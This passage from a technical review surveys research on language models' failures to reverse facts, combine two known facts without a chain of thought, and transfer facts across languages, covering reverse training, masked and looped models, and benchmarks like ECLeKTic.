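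Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether models could classify or compare facts that they could state almost perfectly. For instance, they asked whether a person was born in an even month, or which of two people had the "luckier" university major, according to made-up scores for 100 majors. Some models learned to write the attribute ("October") before answering. The table gives accuracy after training on questions about 50,000 people.

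| Task | Guessing | Immediate answer | Attribute written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd birth month | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Which of two birth months is later | 54.2 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
| Which of two majors is luckier | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |
| Difference between two luckiness scores | 1.0 | 1.1 | 98.4 |

The 95.3% for even months is less impressive than it looks, since there are only twelve months to classify and the model reached only 76% with 10,000 examples. Training the model to write out the attribute first did little to improve its immediate answers. A model trained on a mixture of both kinds of answer still scored only 55% on comparing majors when it had to answer immediately.

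Writing the attribute first works because it splits the task into ordinary forward recall and an easy step on text already in the context. Inverse search can't be split this way, because the model would first have to write the name that the question asks for. Text with an index, such as verse numbers, can be an exception. The 2023 version of GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing the verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. *Pride and Prejudice* has no such numbers for its sentences, and the model gave the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding sentence 0.8% of the time. Newer models do much better on reverse questions, as the results for GPT-5 showed, partly because they can generate candidates and check each one in the forward direction.

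### Rival explanations

Most reversal tests change two things at once. If a model has read "A is the father of B" and fails on "B is the son of whom?", the order may be the obstacle, or the model may never have learned that "son" reverses "father". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the two with questions like these:

| Question after training on "A is the father of B" | Answer | Order of names | Relation word |
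|---|---|---|---|
| A is the father of whom? | B | As trained | As trained |
| Who is the son of A? | B | As trained | Inverse |
| Who is the father of B? | A | Reversed | As trained |
| B is the son of whom? | A | Reversed | Inverse |

In one study, researchers trained models from scratch on invented families. The models could answer more than 95% of questions that needed the inverse word but kept the order used in training. Accuracy was far lower whenever the questions reversed that order. Relations such as "friend", which need no inverse word, showed the same gap. The gap almost disappeared for facts about people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders.

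This is good evidence that order, rather than a missing rule, causes the failure in these models. But the models were small and trained on template sentences, and Zhu and colleagues did not test the gap in a pre-trained model. The rule also became less useful as the models had more families to memorise, and accuracy in the trained order fell below 5% at 200,000 examples. Deeper models recovered much of the loss, which suggests that the shallower ones lacked capacity.

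He, Wei and colleagues (*DiffER*, 2026) argue that missing relational rules do play a part. They studied LLaDA, a *diffusion* language model, which fills in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. After training on statements and questions of the form "A's parent is B", it answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92% of the time but "Whose child is A?" only 24% of the time, although A comes before B in both cases.

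Unfamiliar wording could explain this equally well. The model scored 47% on "Who is B's child?". This question reverses the order and needs the inverse word, but it has the same form as the question the model was trained on. Jang and colleagues' models also failed on an unfamiliar format, even though no inverse relation was involved.

Order can't fully explain the failure either, because a left-to-right model can learn to reverse facts under the right conditions. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) represented each entity with its own vector instead of a name made of tokens. They trained ordinary transformers on many facts in both directions and held back the reverse of others. On the held-back facts, the models' mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first, ranged from 0.81 to 0.98. When the same entities had two-token names, accuracy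 on reversed facts was 0.0%.

Wang and Sun argue that reversal fails because transformers do not *bind* an entity's representation as an input to its representation as an output. In "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", the lower layers assemble Tom from the tokens of his name, while the upper layers produce Mary as an output. The reverse question requires Mary as an input and Tom as an output, and nothing in the network ensures that each person's two representations are connected.

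They add that entities with similar names interfere with each other during learning. Let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors for two people, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the activations that produce them. If both people appear in a training step, the vector for the first changes by

$$\Delta a = -\eta \lVert \alpha \rVert^2 \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - \eta\,(\alpha \cdot \beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

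The second term means that learning about $b$ also moves $a$, and it grows with the overlap between their activations.

Left-to-right training explains why a forward sentence does not directly teach its own reverse, while binding may explain why a model that has seen thousands of other facts in both directions still fails to extend the pattern. Wang and Sun's result contradicts Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that left-to-right models cannot perform inverse search at all, but that result may depend on the set-up. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) also trained a left-to-right model from scratch with nearly all the other facts in both directions, and its reverse accuracy stayed near zero.

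### Training on both orders

The most direct remedy is to train the model on text in the missing direction too. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once as written and once reversed. The results depended heavily on how they reversed the text.

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time |
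| Every word reversed | Time Through Journey A directed Barrington Daphne |
| Names kept whole | A Journey Through Time directed Daphne Barrington |
| Random segments reversed | Through Time / directed A Journey / Daphne Barrington |

Reversed text is something like a second language to the model, which must transfer the facts it learns there to ordinary sentences. On a symbolic task with five-word names, standard training scored 0%, reversing the text word by word scored 2%, and reversing it while keeping names whole scored 100%. Reversing the text in random segments also scored 100%, provided the segments could be as long as the names.

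On Berglund's fictitious celebrities, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at producing names in the reverse direction rose from 0% to 89.7% when the training text was reversed with names kept intact, and to 99% when it was reversed in random segments. Descriptions are longer, and a name detector doesn't keep them together. Accuracy at producing them rose from 4% to only 6% with names kept intact, but to 70% with random segments.

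Training on reversed text also helps in fewer cases than these scores suggest. On the invented biographies, the models could recover a full name from all six attributes 99% of the time, but never from the birth date alone. In a reversed biography the name comes last, so the models learned to predict it from all the attributes together.

Results on real people were also modest. Golovneva and colleagues pre-trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in both directions. Given a parent's name, it named the celebrity child at least once in ten attempts for 10.4% of questions, compared with 3.9% for a model trained with the same computing power on twice as much ordinary text. The model trained in both directions averaged slightly lower on standard benchmarks, at 47.6% against 49.4%.

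*Masked training* hides some tokens in the original text and trains the model to predict them from the words on either side, so the same text trains both directions. *The Factorization Curse* shows that the share of hidden tokens matters. A model trained with a fixed share, as in BERT, got only about a fifth of a simple retrieval task right in either direction, because long names were seldom hidden in full. When the share varied randomly between none and all of the text, accuracy was 100% in both directions. On invented biographies, the same method recovered 68% of full names from birth dates, while left-to-right training recovered none.

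*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found a similar contrast between existing models. After fine-tuning on Berglund's facts, GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on reverse questions, while Llama scored 0%. BICO, a fine-tuning method that gave Llama a bidirectional objective, raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

A model trained to fill in blanks using the text on both sides can still fail to recall facts in reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues reached 86.4% accuracy on the fictitious celebrities by training BERT with masking, and 45% with a version of the method adapted to the left-to-right model Gemma 3 4B. When they repeated the training without ever hiding the entity that the reverse question would ask for, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they ran this test.

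That may help explain why studies of diffusion models disagree. Zhu and colleagues found almost no gap between directions in a small diffusion model, while He and colleagues found a large gap in LLaDA. LLaDA's first stage of training hid tokens throughout each statement, but the question-answering stage that followed hid only the answer, which was always the parent. He and colleagues propose hiding whole names at once and adding some reversed facts, but in their comparison of question formats, this raised LLaDA's score on "Whose parent is B?" only from 24.9% to 26.3%, and on "Who is B's child?" from 46.7% to 49.8%.

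### Cures without reversing every fact

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept left-to-right training and added statements that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". The idea comes from a one-layer model whose weights form a table. For a single pair, it looks like this:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} w_{A \to A} & w_{B \to A} \\ w_{A \to B} & w_{B \to B} \end{pmatrix}.$$

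Training on the forward fact alone raises $w_{A \to B}$ but leaves $w_{B \to A}$, the entry used to answer the reverse question, at zero. Adding the identity statements also raises the two diagonal entries. In this simplified setting, gradient descent favours the table with the smallest *nuclear norm* (the sum of its singular values) among those that fit the data. If the other three entries are 1, the norm is about 2.24 when $w_{B \to A}$ is 0 but only 2 when it is 1, so gradient descent raises $w_{B \to A}$ too. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

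For a real language model they had to change the wording. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented couples, with training items such as these:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob. (six copies)
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The model then answered "The wife of Bob is?" correctly about 50% of the time, but it almost never did so after training on the forward facts alone. When the plainer statement "The name of Alice is Alice" replaced the second item, the model never learned the reverse and often copied the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob.

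The method is fragile in other ways. Accuracy was near 100% when the names were one-token numbers but 10% for three-token names, which fits Wang and Sun's view that assembling entities from tokens is part of the problem. Accuracy also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a training setting, and the main experiments used the value with the best test score. The method may also include more reverse training than it appears to. If the model internally resolves "Alice's husband" to Bob, training on the second item is close to training on the fact that Bob's wife is Alice.

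Wang and Sun instead changed the architecture. Their model follows the *Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (JEPA) and predicts the internal representation of the next entity, not the tokens of its name. This gives an entity the same kind of representation as subject and as object. After training on many facts in both directions, as in their earlier test, the model could reverse other facts it had seen in only one direction. But its performance got worse as it was made deeper and as more entities shared a first or last name. When 20 entities shared each name, the performance of deeper versions dropped almost to zero.

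Adding a *memory layer*, which gives each name its own nearly separate storage, improved the results considerably. An ordinary transformer with the same layer still failed. The design is far from a general remedy because the researchers had to specify where the network represents each entity, and the memory layer depends on every name belonging to exactly one entity.

### One fact or two entries

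A model that answers in both directions may have stored one reversible fact or separate forward and reverse versions. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for signs of a single stored fact in models after masked training had improved their reverse accuracy. They compared the internal activity that leads to B when the model is given A with the activity that leads to A when it is given B. If both came from one stored fact, they should be more alike than the activity for unrelated facts. The two remained far apart in both kinds of model.

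The forward and reverse versions of a fact could still be linked by a consistent transformation. To check this, the researchers subtracted the activity for each reverse fact from the activity for its forward version, then trained a linear probe to tell these differences from the differences between separate facts. In the Gemma model, the probe could not distinguish a fact's own reverse from an unrelated fact. In the BERT-style model, it mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same entity.

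They conclude that both methods behave as if they add a second entry for the reversed fact. The distance measurements used only 20 facts, and a linear probe would miss a more complicated link. But the earlier result also supports this conclusion, since accuracy falls to zero if training never hides the answer to the reverse question.

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) attribute the improvement to shared storage, but their theory is compatible with two entries per fact. In their one-layer model, hiding A in "A is B" during training strengthens a weight from B to A. The reverse question "B is ___" uses the same weight, because position affects only how much attention the blank gives to B. A training step that improves the first prediction therefore tends to improve the other. The weight from A to B is separate,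 and masked training strengthens it by hiding B. The two separate weights explain why the model must be trained to predict both names.

If a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, correcting one can leave the old answer in the other. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes this problem for diffusion models, where an edit fitted to the forward question can fail when the question is reversed, even though the architecture can represent both directions. A correction to a fact in a model's weights therefore needs testing in both directions.

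### Building a valid reversal test

Many relations have no unique inverse. Asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk is a poor test because other bands may have started there. Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge the same problem with asking who was born on a given date, which is one reason to give more weight to their questions that supply all six attributes. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing descriptions that each fit only one person, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) points out. With real facts, the tester can add details until only one answer remains, as Calderon and colleagues do in their question about Love and Money, or accept every correct answer.

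The training text must also state each test fact in only one order, which is easiest to guarantee with invented facts. It should state other facts in both orders and include some reverse questions about them, so that the model doesn't fail just because the format is new. Before scoring the reverse question, the tester should confirm that the model can answer the forward question in wording it hasn't seen. The tester can then use Zhu and colleagues' four questions to tell whether a failure comes from the order or the relation word.

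If a model gives no correct answers, researchers should compare the probability it assigns to the correct name with the probability it assigns to random names from the same set, as Berglund and colleagues did. Low scores should also be compared with chance, since a random guess among 30 possible names is right 3.3% of the time.

High scores on reversed questions also need checking, because a model may only have learned to swap names. Swapping works for "friend" but not for "likes", since Alice can like Bob without Bob liking Alice. *The Factorization Curse* tests for name-swapping with chains of the form A → B → C, asking what comes before B and what comes after. A model trained on unmarked reversed text answered only about half of these questions correctly, and in 44% of cases it gave the entity from the wrong side. With markers around the reversed text, the model answered every question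 correctly.

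## Testing whether a model can combine two facts it knows

Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and the Boardwalk was a club in Manchester. A model that can recall both facts may still fail the two-hop question of which city Oasis first played in if it has to answer immediately. Even a correct answer doesn't necessarily show that the model combined the facts. Oasis is a Manchester band, and the two names appear together in many articles, so the model could answer "Manchester" without retrieving the Boardwalk.

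### Excluding shortcuts and guesses

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test designed to rule out two shortcuts. In the first, the entity in the question and the answer appear together in training text, as in the Oasis example. In the second, the model guesses the answer from the question's wording. For example, "United States" is a decent guess for which country hosted the Summer Olympics in a person's birth year, whoever the person is.

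The researchers started from pairs of well-known facts that people rarely write about together, such as a person's birth year and the winner of that year's Nobel Prize in Literature. They dropped pairs in which a second route led to the same answer. For example, the United States hosted the Summer Olympics in 1984, the year Scarlett Johansson was born, but a model could also reach that answer from her country of birth. They also dropped names that give away the bridge entity, which links the two facts, such as the University of Washington. This left about 100,000 questions. The researchers then searched 4.8 billion documents from public training corpora and removed every question whose starting entity and answer appeared in the same document, which left only 7,232.

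To catch guesses, they also gave each model stripped versions of the question, such as one asking for the Olympic host country in the birth year of an unnamed person. If a model got both the full question and a stripped version right, they excluded that question for that model. They did the same when a model listed several candidates or wrote out the bridge entity before answering. The score is then

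$$C = \frac{N(\text{both facts and the two-hop question correct})}{N(\text{both facts correct})}.$$

The guessing rule removes only correct answers, some of which may have been genuine, so $C$ probably errs on the low side.

The best models of 2024 did badly overall but very well on one type of question:

| Model | All questions | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
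| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

The overall figure is weak evidence about two-hop questions in general, because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge. The country figure comes from at most 166 questions, most of them about national anthems. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o scored 92.8% overall, so it had the facts and could combine them in writing.

Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about countries appear together more often in pre-training data. The first step, finding the bridge entity, may also be easier when that entity is a country. When the researchers patched hidden states from phrases like "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" into other prompts, the model produced the bridge entity more often if it was a country. A person's name often hints at a country but gives no hint of a birth year.

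On a comparable set of questions without the filters, the average score was about three times higher. In Compositional Celebrities, an earlier two-hop dataset, 85% of the questions had a starting entity and answer that appeared together in a single public corpus.

A corpus search can't prove that a closed model never saw the two names together, but OLMo 7B is an open model, so researchers can check its training data exactly. For 110 two-hop questions, OLMo knew both facts at some stage of training and did not seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the single facts first. This suggests that a small model can combine facts it never saw together, but only rarely.

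### Two invented facts, or one

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided the problem of unknown training data by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 invented trios. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. For 450 trios, the training data also contained the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, so that the models could learn the task. For the other 243, the training data contained each fact in 30 paraphrases but never the two facts combined.

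All four models learned the single facts and could combine the held-back ones by writing out a chain of thought. When they had to answer immediately, all four scored at chance. In the two open models, throughout training, the loss on the right answers was nearly identical to the loss on answers shuffled at random between questions, so the models had made no progress towards the right answers. Berglund and colleagues also found no sign of learning when they tested reversed facts.

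One possible cause is that the facts are stored in the wrong order across the layers. If a model retrieves "Russ's spouse is Hay" in layer 20 but can look up Hay's birthplace only in layer 10, it identifies the bridge entity too late to look up the birthplace. Facts scattered at random across the layers would still be in a workable order about half the time, so this can't fully explain a score at chance. Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by training only the lower layers of Llama on the first facts and only higher layers on the second facts. Immediate answers did not improve. They then rewarded the model for representing "Hay" in its hidden state at the end of the phrase "Russ's spouse". The model learned to do this for the trios it trained on, but not for new ones.

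The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. When the facts share a training document, though, a model may simply learn to associate Russ with Showing.

In another test, the researchers paired an invented fact with a real one. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, has Scala as a favourite programming language, and then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It immediately answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions, or about 30% of those for which it recalled both facts. No existing document could have linked an invented person to the creator of Scala, so the model must have combined the facts itself.

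Balesni and colleagues call this result surprising and do not explain it. But in all of these tests the real fact came second, and experiments on smaller models suggest that this order is what matters.

### Why the second fact is the obstacle

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on all 40,000 facts about an artificial world of 2,000 entities, and on 273,600 two-hop questions with answers. Each fact is a string of three symbols (an entity, a relation and a second entity), and each question is an entity followed by two relations. The questions used only 95% of the facts, and I call those facts *practised*.

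 The other 5% appeared in training only on their own, and are *unpractised*. Test questions can then combine the two kinds in four ways:

| First fact | Second fact | Result on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect, after long training |
| Unpractised | Practised | Clear improvement, later still |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance |

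The model learned to answer its training questions early but began to answer new ones only much later, a delay called *grokking*. More training never helped when the model had not practised using a fact as the second of a pair, even though it knew every fact on its own.

To see where the process breaks down, Zhang and colleagues first translated the hidden states at each layer into vocabulary symbols. By layer 5, the hidden state at the first relation clearly indicated the bridge entity. After that layer, the probability of the final answer began to rise at the second relation. The lower layers therefore find the bridge entity, which the upper layers use to produce the answer.

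They then patched the hidden state for the bridge entity at layer 5. For the Oasis question, this meant replacing the "Boardwalk" state produced by "Oasis's first venue" with one produced by another fact that also leads to the Boardwalk. Early in training, the model usually answered incorrectly after the replacement. Later, it still answered correctly if the replacement came from a practised fact, and at about the same time it began to answer new questions made of practised facts. Later still, it also answered correctly with replacements from unpractised facts, and its accuracy rose on questions with an unpractised first fact. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model was using the state. By the end of training, different routes to the Boardwalk produced much the same hidden state, largely regardless of whether the first fact was practised.

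The remaining failure has to lie in the second step. Write $h_e$ for the hidden state that represents an entity $e$, with $e_2$ as the bridge and $e_3$ as the answer. In a two-hop question, the upper layers must carry out

$$(h_{e_2}, r_2) \rightarrow h_{e_3} \rightarrow e_3.$$

When the model trains on the second fact alone, the lower layers retrieve the answer and the upper layers only learn to convert it into output, $h_{e_3} \rightarrow e_3$. The upper layers therefore get no training in looking up the answer. In support of this, a linear map could predict the final hidden state from the one at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions.

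A good linear fit doesn't prove that the upper layers can't do anything else, but the next experiment is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues trained only the upper layers on the unpractised facts, supplying the entity and relation as hidden states instead of symbols. Accuracy rose substantially on both kinds of question the model had failed, although the extra training included no two-hop questions. The model apparently needs the second fact in two places, and ordinary training on single facts stores it in only one.

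This would explain the results with invented people. Pre-training text probably combines the fact about Scala's creator with many others, so it counts as practised, while nobody had combined Hay's birthplace with anything. The explanation also predicts that models would fail to combine a real first fact with an invented second one, which Balesni and colleagues did not test.

Their layer-order experiment failed even with the second facts in higher layers, but it may not be a counterexample, because those layers learned Hay's birthplace from sentences that contained the word "Hay". The hidden state may be different when the model has just retrieved Hay as Russ's spouse. Balesni and colleagues suggest the same mismatch between an entity as output and as input, and it closely resembles the binding problem that Wang and Sun blame for the reversal curse.

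When a model fails, the second fact therefore deserves the closer look. If a model fails to name the city where Oasis first played, the tester can ask about other acts that played at the Boardwalk, then about Oasis and other venues. If the model also fails on the other acts, the problem is probably the fact about the Boardwalk's location.

### People who never appear in combined facts

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, ran a similar test in English. They rebuilt Allen-Zhu and Li's 100,000 invented biographies and gave each person a friend and an enemy, so that a question could combine two facts, such as when someone's friend was born. The pre-training data included every biography, but the sentences that combined two facts covered only one group of people. Everyone's friend and enemy belonged to their own group.

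The table shows results for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model after further fine-tuning on questions. The "exposed" people are those in the group with combined sentences, but the fine-tuning questions did not cover the people tested here.

| Combined sentences in pre-training | Exposed, two-hop | Unexposed, single fact | Unexposed, two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| English, friend or enemy named | 2% | 89% | 2% |
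| English, friend or enemy not named | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Both kinds, in English and as data triples | 76% | 82% | 1% |

None of the nine kinds of added text raised accuracy on unexposed people above 2%. A Llama-style model showed the same pattern, and models with 354 and 774 million parameters did no better on unexposed people than the small model.

The 76% is weaker evidence of combining facts than it looks. Sentences that leave out the friend's name appear to state the two-hop answer directly, so the model could have memorised it. Sentences that name the friend don't give the answer directly, and on their own they did not help. Accuracy on three-hop questions also stayed at 1–2%, even for exposed people. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the added text probably taught associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

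The design also can't show whether the person's exposure matters or the friend's. Unexposed people had only unexposed friends, so both facts in a question about them were unpractised. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the friend is the one who needs to appear in combined sentences.

### Large models on natural facts

Karmim and colleagues argue that larger models would fail in the same way, because adding parameters cannot replace a missing training signal. However, large commercial models have become much better at answering two-hop questions immediately. One set of questions combines well-known but largely unrelated facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5% on this set.

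| Model | Two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were helped by filler in the prompt, which counted from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer. Without this filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Filler adds no facts or layers, so it can't send a bridge entity back through the early layers, but it gives the model more positions at which to process the question in parallel. Some of the failures must therefore come from limits on computation, not from facts that the model could never have combined.

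Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off. The test therefore started the model's answer for it and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. The model may still have done some hidden reasoning, but its near-chance results on four-hop questions suggest that this had little effect.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, went further. A small test compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written prompts, with at least 20 attempts at each and no reasoning tokens reported. Several questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the one who gave his name to a certain airport, and each version described the city it serves less directly than the last:

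| The airport serves | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The last national capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The last national capital down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage measures how reliably a model answers one particular question, so it doesn't estimate the model's accuracy on such questions in general. Still, Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts, and accuracy fell as the chain grew longer, as we would expect if the model were working through the steps.

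### Scale, co-occurrence or a general skill

Size alone doesn't explain these gains well. It made no difference in Karmim's models, though all were tiny by current standards. In Yang's test, GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. Accuracy rose much more with size when the models used a chain of thought. The newest commercial models may be larger, but they also differ in their training data and methods, and their developers don't publish enough to separate the effects.

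Co-occurrence accounts for many successes on older benchmarks, as the threefold drop in Yang's filtered test shows, but it is less likely to explain the newer results. Few documents mention both Tesla's age at death and the element with that atomic number, and fewer still would contain the chain from Einstein's birthplace to an airport. However, nobody has searched a training corpus for these pairs, so some may appear together there.

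A general skill at combining facts fits the newer results better, but the small models suggest an important restriction. The procedure they learned worked for new pairs of facts, but only if the model had practised using the second fact in combination with others. A model trained on far more text will have seen far more facts combined. For instance, writers often mention the anthem of someone's home country without naming the country, which gives a model practice in retrieving the anthem from a description. On this view, the skill is general but works only with facts the model has practised combining, and the number of such facts grows with the training data.

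The evidence for this is indirect. Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52% on a subset of better-known facts, which is consistent with it, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. A stronger test would be to teach a model like Astra two invented facts in separate documents, as Balesni and colleagues did with GPT-4o. If the model still scored at chance on combining them, the restriction would apply even to models that can chain four or five real facts.

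### Do looped networks cure the failure?

Astra's architecture is another possible explanation. *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that Astra is a *looped* transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers several times before it produces a token. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more capable model, not to looping. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, cautions that *The Information* may have misunderstood the method. He adds that extra passes let a model do more computation before each token, but so does making the model larger.

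For two-hop questions, looping has a more specific attraction. If $f_\theta$ is the whole stack of layers and $h^{(k)}$ the hidden states after $k$ passes, a looped model computes

$$h^{(k+1)} = f_\theta(h^{(k)}).$$

The first pass can find the bridge entity, and the second can look up the fact about that entity in the same weights, so the model needs to store each fact in only one place.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested this on an artificial world of the same size and design as Zhang's. Models with four or eight layers never learned to combine two unpractised facts when they ran each layer once, but a four-layer model did when it looped through its layers two or more times. It first memorised its training questions, within about a hundred epochs (passes through the data), and then learned to answer new questions about practised facts. It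 learned to combine unpractised facts thousands of epochs later, only after it had nearly perfected the questions about practised ones. Looping more times at test time also let these models answer questions with longer chains than any in training, although too many loops made the answers worse.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a model whose top four layers shared weights with the bottom four. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% when only the second fact was unpractised and to 84% when both were. Accuracy was lower on English questions built from real-world facts, where their two looped models scored 74–79% when only the second fact was unpractised and 62–66% when both were.

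Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) dispute in *DiscoLoop* that looping is enough. Their plain looped model correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about practised facts but only 8.3% of those about unpractised ones. After the first pass, the model assigned the right bridge entity a probability of almost 1, so it had completed the first step. Yet the hidden state had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the vector that represents the same entity as an input (identical directions would give 1). The second pass had learned to look up facts using those input vectors.

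They tested this by mixing the input vector $w_b$ of the bridge entity $b$ into its hidden state between the two passes:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\, w_b.$$

Without further training, accuracy on unpractised facts rose to 25.9% at $\alpha = 0.1$ and to nearly 100% at about $\alpha = 0.5$. The model had stored the fact and found the bridge, but represented the bridge in the wrong form. DiscoLoop, the proposed architecture, builds a similar correction into every pass. It reached near-perfect accuracy on this test and about 95% on an English version.

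The results conflict less than they seem to. Fu and colleagues point out that their test is harder, because their unpractised facts concern a separate set of entities that never appear in any training combination. In Kohli's setup, an entity with an unpractised fact usually has other facts that are practised. Fu's model also trained on only two questions per practised fact, compared with about seven in the other two studies. It never came close to perfect accuracy on practised facts, the point at which Kohli and colleagues saw the model begin to combine unpractised facts too.

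A similar measurement by Zhang and colleagues supports Fu's diagnosis. In their looped model, which did generalise, the similarity between the bridge entity's hidden state and its input vector was 0.68, compared with 0.35 in the ordinary model. Looping seems to work when training also makes these two vectors similar, which looping doesn't guarantee.

A model can also learn to combine facts without looping. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) kept an ordinary eight-layer model and changed only the training data. They showed the model every fact a second time, adding a placeholder symbol to put the fact's relation in the position of the second relation in a two-hop question. The model then learned to combine facts with complete accuracy, even those it had never seen in a two-hop question during training.

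The change worked only under certain conditions. When the researchers left the practised facts out of the new format, the model failed on unpractised ones. When they removed the two-hop training questions, it failed on everything. When they showed only some of the unpractised facts in the new format, the model generalised only partly, or not at all in a larger artificial world. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format links the unpractised facts to the practised ones, which the model has already learned to combine. Their method requires each relation to have a fixed position in a short string of symbols, and ordinary English sentences don't provide this.

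## Testing a fact in another language

The Sarwadharma inscription, an artifact from eastern Java dating from 1269, has an article only in the Indonesian Wikipedia. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman and Shaham, 2025) uses the inscription to illustrate a common failure, in which a model can give details about it in Indonesian but not in Chinese or German.

The training loss does not require a fact learned in one language to carry over to another, so transfer depends on whether the model represents the question similarly in both languages.

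### Why comparing accuracy is not enough

Comparing a model's scores on the same questions in two languages can overstate or understate how much knowledge transfers between them. A model may do equally well in English and German because it read each fact in both languages. *Skill Issue* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models often store such facts twice, once for each language, instead of sharing them. Names spelled the same in both languages also help the model answer, and so does guessing. For example, it can guess from an Iranian name that the person was born in Tehran.

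A gap in accuracy between two languages doesn't prove that transfer failed. The model may read one language less well, or the training data may have stated the facts in both languages but more often in one. Some answers may also be easier to guess in one language. A proper test has to control which language the model learned each fact in and estimate how well it would score without that knowledge.

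### Facts documented in one language

ECLeKTic, a benchmark from Google, approximates this control with Wikipedia. For the accompanying paper, also titled *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) selected articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. They wrote 384 questions from these articles and translated each into the other 11 languages. The *source* language is the one with the article, and the others are *target* languages. The benchmark has two scores:

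$$S_{\text{overall}} = \frac{N(\text{source and target correct})}{N(\text{all})}, \qquad S_{\text{transfer}} = \frac{N(\text{source and target correct})}{N(\text{source correct})}.$$

| Model | Overall | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6% | 77.0% |

The last row comes from Goldman and Shaham's April 2025 announcement, so current models probably do better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score divided by its transfer score is about 68%, which is the share of questions it answered correctly in the source language. Of the 47 points it lost overall, about 32 were for questions it got wrong even in the source language, and only about 16 were due to failed transfer.

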